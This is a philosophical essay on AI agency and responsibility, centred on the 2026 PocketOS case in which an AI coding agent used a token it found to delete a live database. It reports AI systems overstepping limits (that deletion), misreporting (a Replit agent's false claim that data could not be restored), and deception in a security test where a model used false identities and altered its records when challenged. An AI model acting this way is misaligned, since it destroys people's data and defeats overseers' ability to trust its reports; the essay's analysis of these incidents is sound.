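Many philosophers think that agency requires real internal states, not just predictable behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some AI systems may qualify as agents even on this view. Its example is "language agents", which use a language model to store observations and plans as sentences and then choose actions based on them. On Jerry Fodor's theory, to believe something is to have an inner representation that plays the right part in producing behaviour. The stored sentences seem to play that part. Language agents also seem to have beliefs on theories that treat a belief as a disposition to act and reason in certain ways.

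The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which holds that a belief is whatever state plays the role that scientific psychology discovers in creatures like us. AI systems work so differently inside that a psychofunctionalist may deny that they have beliefs. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely a believer's inner workings must resemble a human's.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more negative, and concludes that there is no strong evidence for the intentionality or agency people attribute to language models. One argument it examines is Grindrod's, which applies Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning to language models. Roughly, a model's words are about the world if the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and how things are. The reply is that the words could have meaning in this sense without the model meaning anything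 by them, just as a railway timetable is about trains but has no beliefs about them.

This reply works against Grindrod's argument as evidence of a mind, but it doesn't count against Fodor's theory. A language agent's stored sentences affect what it does next, whereas a timetable doesn't use its contents to decide anything.

Whichever theory is right, claims about a particular case need their own evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that deceiving someone requires giving them false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. Researchers should be careful about using the word "deception" where they cannot show this. The same caution applies to mistakes, because saying that a system destroyed something by mistake implies that it represented the thing as something else.

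### Agency without intelligence, and goals that belong to people

In a 2023 paper that Striano quotes in *Can artificial agents act?*, Luciano Floridi says that AI has "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". On this view, a machine understands nothing but can still act, so Floridi thinks the debate about beliefs is focused on the wrong thing.

Floridi and Jeff Sanders set out conditions for such agency in 2004. An agent must affect and respond to its surroundings, be able to operate without outside influence, and learn from earlier interactions. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features we choose to observe. If we observe only these three abilities, a person and a learning machine can both be agents, although the person also has intentions.

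Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, objects that this leaves out goals. She imagines software that monitors its users' mental health and, when the signs are unclear, overestimates the risk of self-harm. We can explain the overestimate only by its designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help. The software may set itself smaller goals, but they serve a human goal. Popa therefore allows AI systems at most a minimal kind of agency. An animal's goals, such as survival, do not depend on a designer.

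As the example of the herding dog showed, a goal can come from someone else and still be the agent's own. Popa's argument is stronger as a claim about what explains the system's behaviour now, since engineers will retrain or replace software that stops serving their purpose. But the argument is more convincing for ends than for means. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that agents working over long periods may form intermediate goals that their operators never specified. If a system adopts a means that its user would have forbidden, calling that means the user's goal too is misleading.

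Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency. He thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome and a conscious decision. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because its developers built in some randomness. When a system does not work properly, manufacturers and operators adjust it as they would any other tool.

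Some of these requirements are too strict. Sprinters and tennis players act without making a conscious decision just beforehand, and List would reject the argument from determinism because human bodies may be deterministic too. Rehak's claim that AI systems contain no internal representation of their situation is also doubtful. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton say that the layers of a language model can contain patterns that function much like categories. Rehak's claim that someone else sets the system's task is more plausible, but Popa makes the same point and thinks it is compatible with a minimal form of agency.

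### Profiles and types

Chai and Railton don't try to draw a line between agents and everything else. They list seven capacities that come in degrees:

1. representing one's surroundings, oneself and the available options
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. estimating how valuable each option is likely to be
4. choosing and starting an action on that basis
5. planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
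6. learning from results that differ from what one expected
7. doing all this without outside control

Agents differ in which of these capacities they have, and to what degree. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is also limited. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. A grain of sand that followed the same path as the larva would not be an agent, because the current would only be carrying it.

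AI agents built on language models have much higher agency profiles. People still set most of the agents' goals but leave them free to form sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton think this freedom makes such systems useful, since nobody would take a driverless taxi if they had to specify every turn. The same freedom is also a distinctive source of risk, because the passenger gives up control over how the car reaches the destination.

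Fourie asks what type of agency an AI system might have, which a profile does not show. In his August 2026 typology, agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He sorts the eight resulting combinations by how widely people accept them.

| Combination | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
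| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation that owns property | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that people hold responsible for a war | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation with moral obligations | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal or, possibly, an AI system | Controversial |
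| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system with moral obligations | Controversial |

The typology's main advantage is that it separates the last two rows. A legislature could give an AI system's acts legal effects of their own without deciding that the system is a moral agent. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any current AI is one. But the typology has no place for a bacterium or a spider, which may act without being a moral or legal agent. It helps us classify an AI system only once we have decided that the system acts.

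### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in a public statement, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent consisted of Cursor, a programming tool, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the storage volume containing the live data.

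According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups were also deleted, because Railway stored them in the same place. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records of customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the missing data.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the request, the token and the recovery. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a request sent directly by a program took effect at once. Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says he created it to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could delete data. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but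 admits that it wasn't obvious which to choose. Other people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he replied that he hadn't given it access and that the agent had found it.

The agent's aim is less certain. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect "staging only" and had not checked. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The model wrote the reply after the event, when Crane asked it to explain a disaster, and the reply isn't a record of what led to the deletion request. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive "git" commands. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule may not strictly have applied.

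AI agents sometimes give false accounts of such incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

In the PocketOS case, other evidence supports the agent's explanation. The task concerned the test system, nobody had asked for a deletion, and losing the live data would not have helped with the task. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had also confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. It is therefore reasonable to suppose that neither Crane nor the agent aimed to destroy the live data.

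### Four verdicts on the deletion

The main accounts of agency disagree about whether the AI system deleted the database, in the sense of being the agent of the deletion.

| Account | Was the AI system the agent? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes, if it intended to delete the volume | Whether it had beliefs and desires that caused the request |
| Hyman | Yes | Whether it caused the loss and, for the system as a whole, whether its parts worked together |
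| Minimal agency | No, on the original conditions | Whether its norms come from its own organisation |
| Intentional stance | Probably | How well beliefs and desires predict its behaviour over many tasks |

Suppose the system did intend to delete that volume, because it took the volume to contain only test data. On Davidson's account, it then deleted the live database unintentionally, just as the officer who mistook the *Bismarck* for the *Tirpitz* sank the *Bismarck* unintentionally. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems can't meet Davidson's requirements because their representations come from human developers, whereas an agent's must arise within the agent. This seems a poor reason in the PocketOS case. No developer told the system that the volume was safe to delete. If the system represented it that way, the representation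 came from its training and the situation it was in. To apply Davidson's account, we should ask instead whether the system had such a representation and whether that representation caused the request.

Whether the system had intentions may affect what we should say a human being did. If it had none, it was an instrument, and by Davidson's formula whoever set it to work deleted the database unintentionally. If it did have intentions, its own choice came between the person's action and the loss, as Smith's did when Jones got him to shoot Clifford, and it is less clear that the person deleted the database.

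On Hyman's theory, agency requires no intention, but we still have to identify which thing acted. The language model produced the text of the request, Cursor sent it, and Railway's computers erased the volume. On Hyman's first claim, each can count as an agent if it helped bring about the loss. On his second, the agent is the model and Cursor combined, since neither could have done the task alone and their parts work together to serve it. Headlines reporting that Claude deleted the database were therefore slightly inaccurate.

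The conditions for minimal agency have led to opposite conclusions about AI. Longin thinks that every AI system meets them, while Barandiaran and Almendros, whose conclusion Fourie reports, hold that current language models are not agents. They disagree mainly about the norm. For Longin, it is enough that someone programmed the system to pursue a goal, such as reducing its errors. Yet he also says that an agent must generate its norms itself, as Barandiaran and colleagues originally required. By that standard, the PocketOS agent does not qualify. The deletion was a disaster for the car rental firms, but it did not threaten whatever keeps the AI system going. Popa's more generous conclusion depends on allowing the norm to come from people.

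Dennett's standard for the intentional stance is successful prediction on a large scale. The stance can explain the deletion by saying that the system wanted to get rid of the mismatch and believed that the volume held nothing important, but it is easy to find a belief and a desire that fit a past event. Anyone who had assumed that the system accepted its safety rules would have wrongly predicted that it would ask first.

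Engineers could test whether the system acted on a mistaken belief by giving it the same task many times and varying what it reads about the volume. If it stopped deleting the volume when the label was "live", that would support the explanation. If the label made no difference, it would be more accurate to say that the system tends to delete things when credentials don't match.

Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence explains its behaviour by calling it a next-word predictor. Dennett would see no contradiction, because the two descriptions belong to different stances and we should use whichever helps us predict what the system will do. For Davidson, the claim that the agent decided is either true or false, however useful it may be.

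### How people divide cause and blame

Most people who judge such incidents have no theory of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments on how British and American adults divide responsibility between an AI system and the people involved. Participants read a short story in which someone hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

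In the first experiment, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do so by hacking. The 50 participants gave the system an average rating of 80.4 for causing the losses and the user 42.2. The average ratings for blame were 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user.

The second experiment varied how much the AI system chose for itself, with between 52 and 56 participants reading each version.

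| What the user told the AI system | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking banks | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| To make money | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| Neither of these; it chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the user had done more to cause the losses, although the AI system carried it out. When the system chose the method, whether it also chose the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that people care about who chose the harmful means, and Popa's argument about human goals is also weakest on this point.

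The third experiment reversed the roles, with 160 new participants. When an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants rated the person over 90 for both cause and blame, and the AI system under 30. People therefore blame an AI system for choosing to hack, but less than they blame a human for the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI system to the scenario. If the developer had skipped its security tests, participants thought it had contributed about as much to the losses as the system that did the hacking. Adding the developer hardly changed the ratings for the AI system but lowered the user's.

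In the last experiment, the story described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the tool scored 78.4 for cause and the language model 68.7. The user scored 25.0, compared with 50.9 among the earlier participants who read about a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both versions.

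These stories differ from the PocketOS case because the AI system hacked to make money, so the losses were not a side effect that it failed to notice. Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants whether the system intended the losses, although about a quarter of the explanations in the first experiment mentioned intention or foresight.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, come closer to unintended harm by comparing cases in which an agent causes harm with cases in which it avoids harm by luck. They conclude that there was no general difference in how much people blamed a robot, a human being or a corporation for the same decision, although Carro and Lagnado cite them as showing that people blame the robot less. People did blame an AI agent less when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck, and thought that it had known less. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once harm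 has occurred, people want someone who can answer for it, and so look for someone other than the machine.

Neither study addresses Knobe's question about side effects. An experimenter could do this by replacing the chairman in Knobe's scenario with an AI system, but as with the chairman, participants' answers would be poor evidence of what the system intended.

### What the word "agent" may hide

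Rehak worries that calling an AI system an agent diverts attention from the companies that build and use it. Popa makes a similar point about the "responsibility gap", an idea that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns to do things its makers could not predict or control. Popa thinks the gap appears only because people leave human goals out of the description. One of Matthias's examples is a robot toy that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa replies that the designers meant the toy to entertain children, which ought to include not hurting them, so we can still ask whether they designed and tested it properly.

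Carro and Lagnado's last experiment gives this worry some support, since describing the machinery in more detail halved the share of the cause that participants assigned to the user. But they did not test the word "agent" itself, and participants readily held developers responsible even when the AI system had chosen to hack. The people involved were also blamed in the PocketOS case. Crane's headline is about an AI agent that confessed, but most of his statement is about the failings of Cursor and Railway, and his critics blamed him.

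Striano resists Rehak's conclusion for a different reason. He says that holding builders responsible for everything a trained machine does would be like holding his parents and teachers responsible for his article. The comparison is unconvincing because builders, unlike parents, sell their machines as products, can test them in thousands of situations before release, and can withdraw them after a fault.

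Refusing to call AI systems agents can also obscure why harm occurred. The PocketOS agent found the token without being told to look for one and used it for something nobody had requested. If we treat the system only as a tool, we may overlook this and look for the cause of the loss only in the token and the missing confirmation step. Those mattered too, and Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. But to prevent similar harm, engineers also need to know when the system takes such shortcuts, and the most natural way to find out is to ask what it is trying to do and what information it is using.

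This matters more as systems become better at finding ways to reach a goal. Fourie describes a security test in which Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, created several false identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator who called this only a malfunction would struggle to explain why the steps fitted together so well, or to guess what the model might try next.

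Describing an AI system as the source of a harm can also help find the people behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* discusses a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see what the attacking agent was doing but not whose it was. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed something odd in one of its own tests, and the two companies made the connection only when they compared their investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace such agents from their behaviour to the account of a person or firm, by planting distinctive text where the agents will read it and asking AI companies to search their logs for it.

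Overlooking how these systems choose their means seems harder to avoid than overlooking the people involved. An investigator can say that the PocketOS agent deleted the database and still ask who stored a powerful token where it could find it. Someone who starts by denying that the system did anything has less reason to ask why it chose deletion. That question matters because a 48-hour delay at Railway will not help if the system next takes a shortcut somewhere else.
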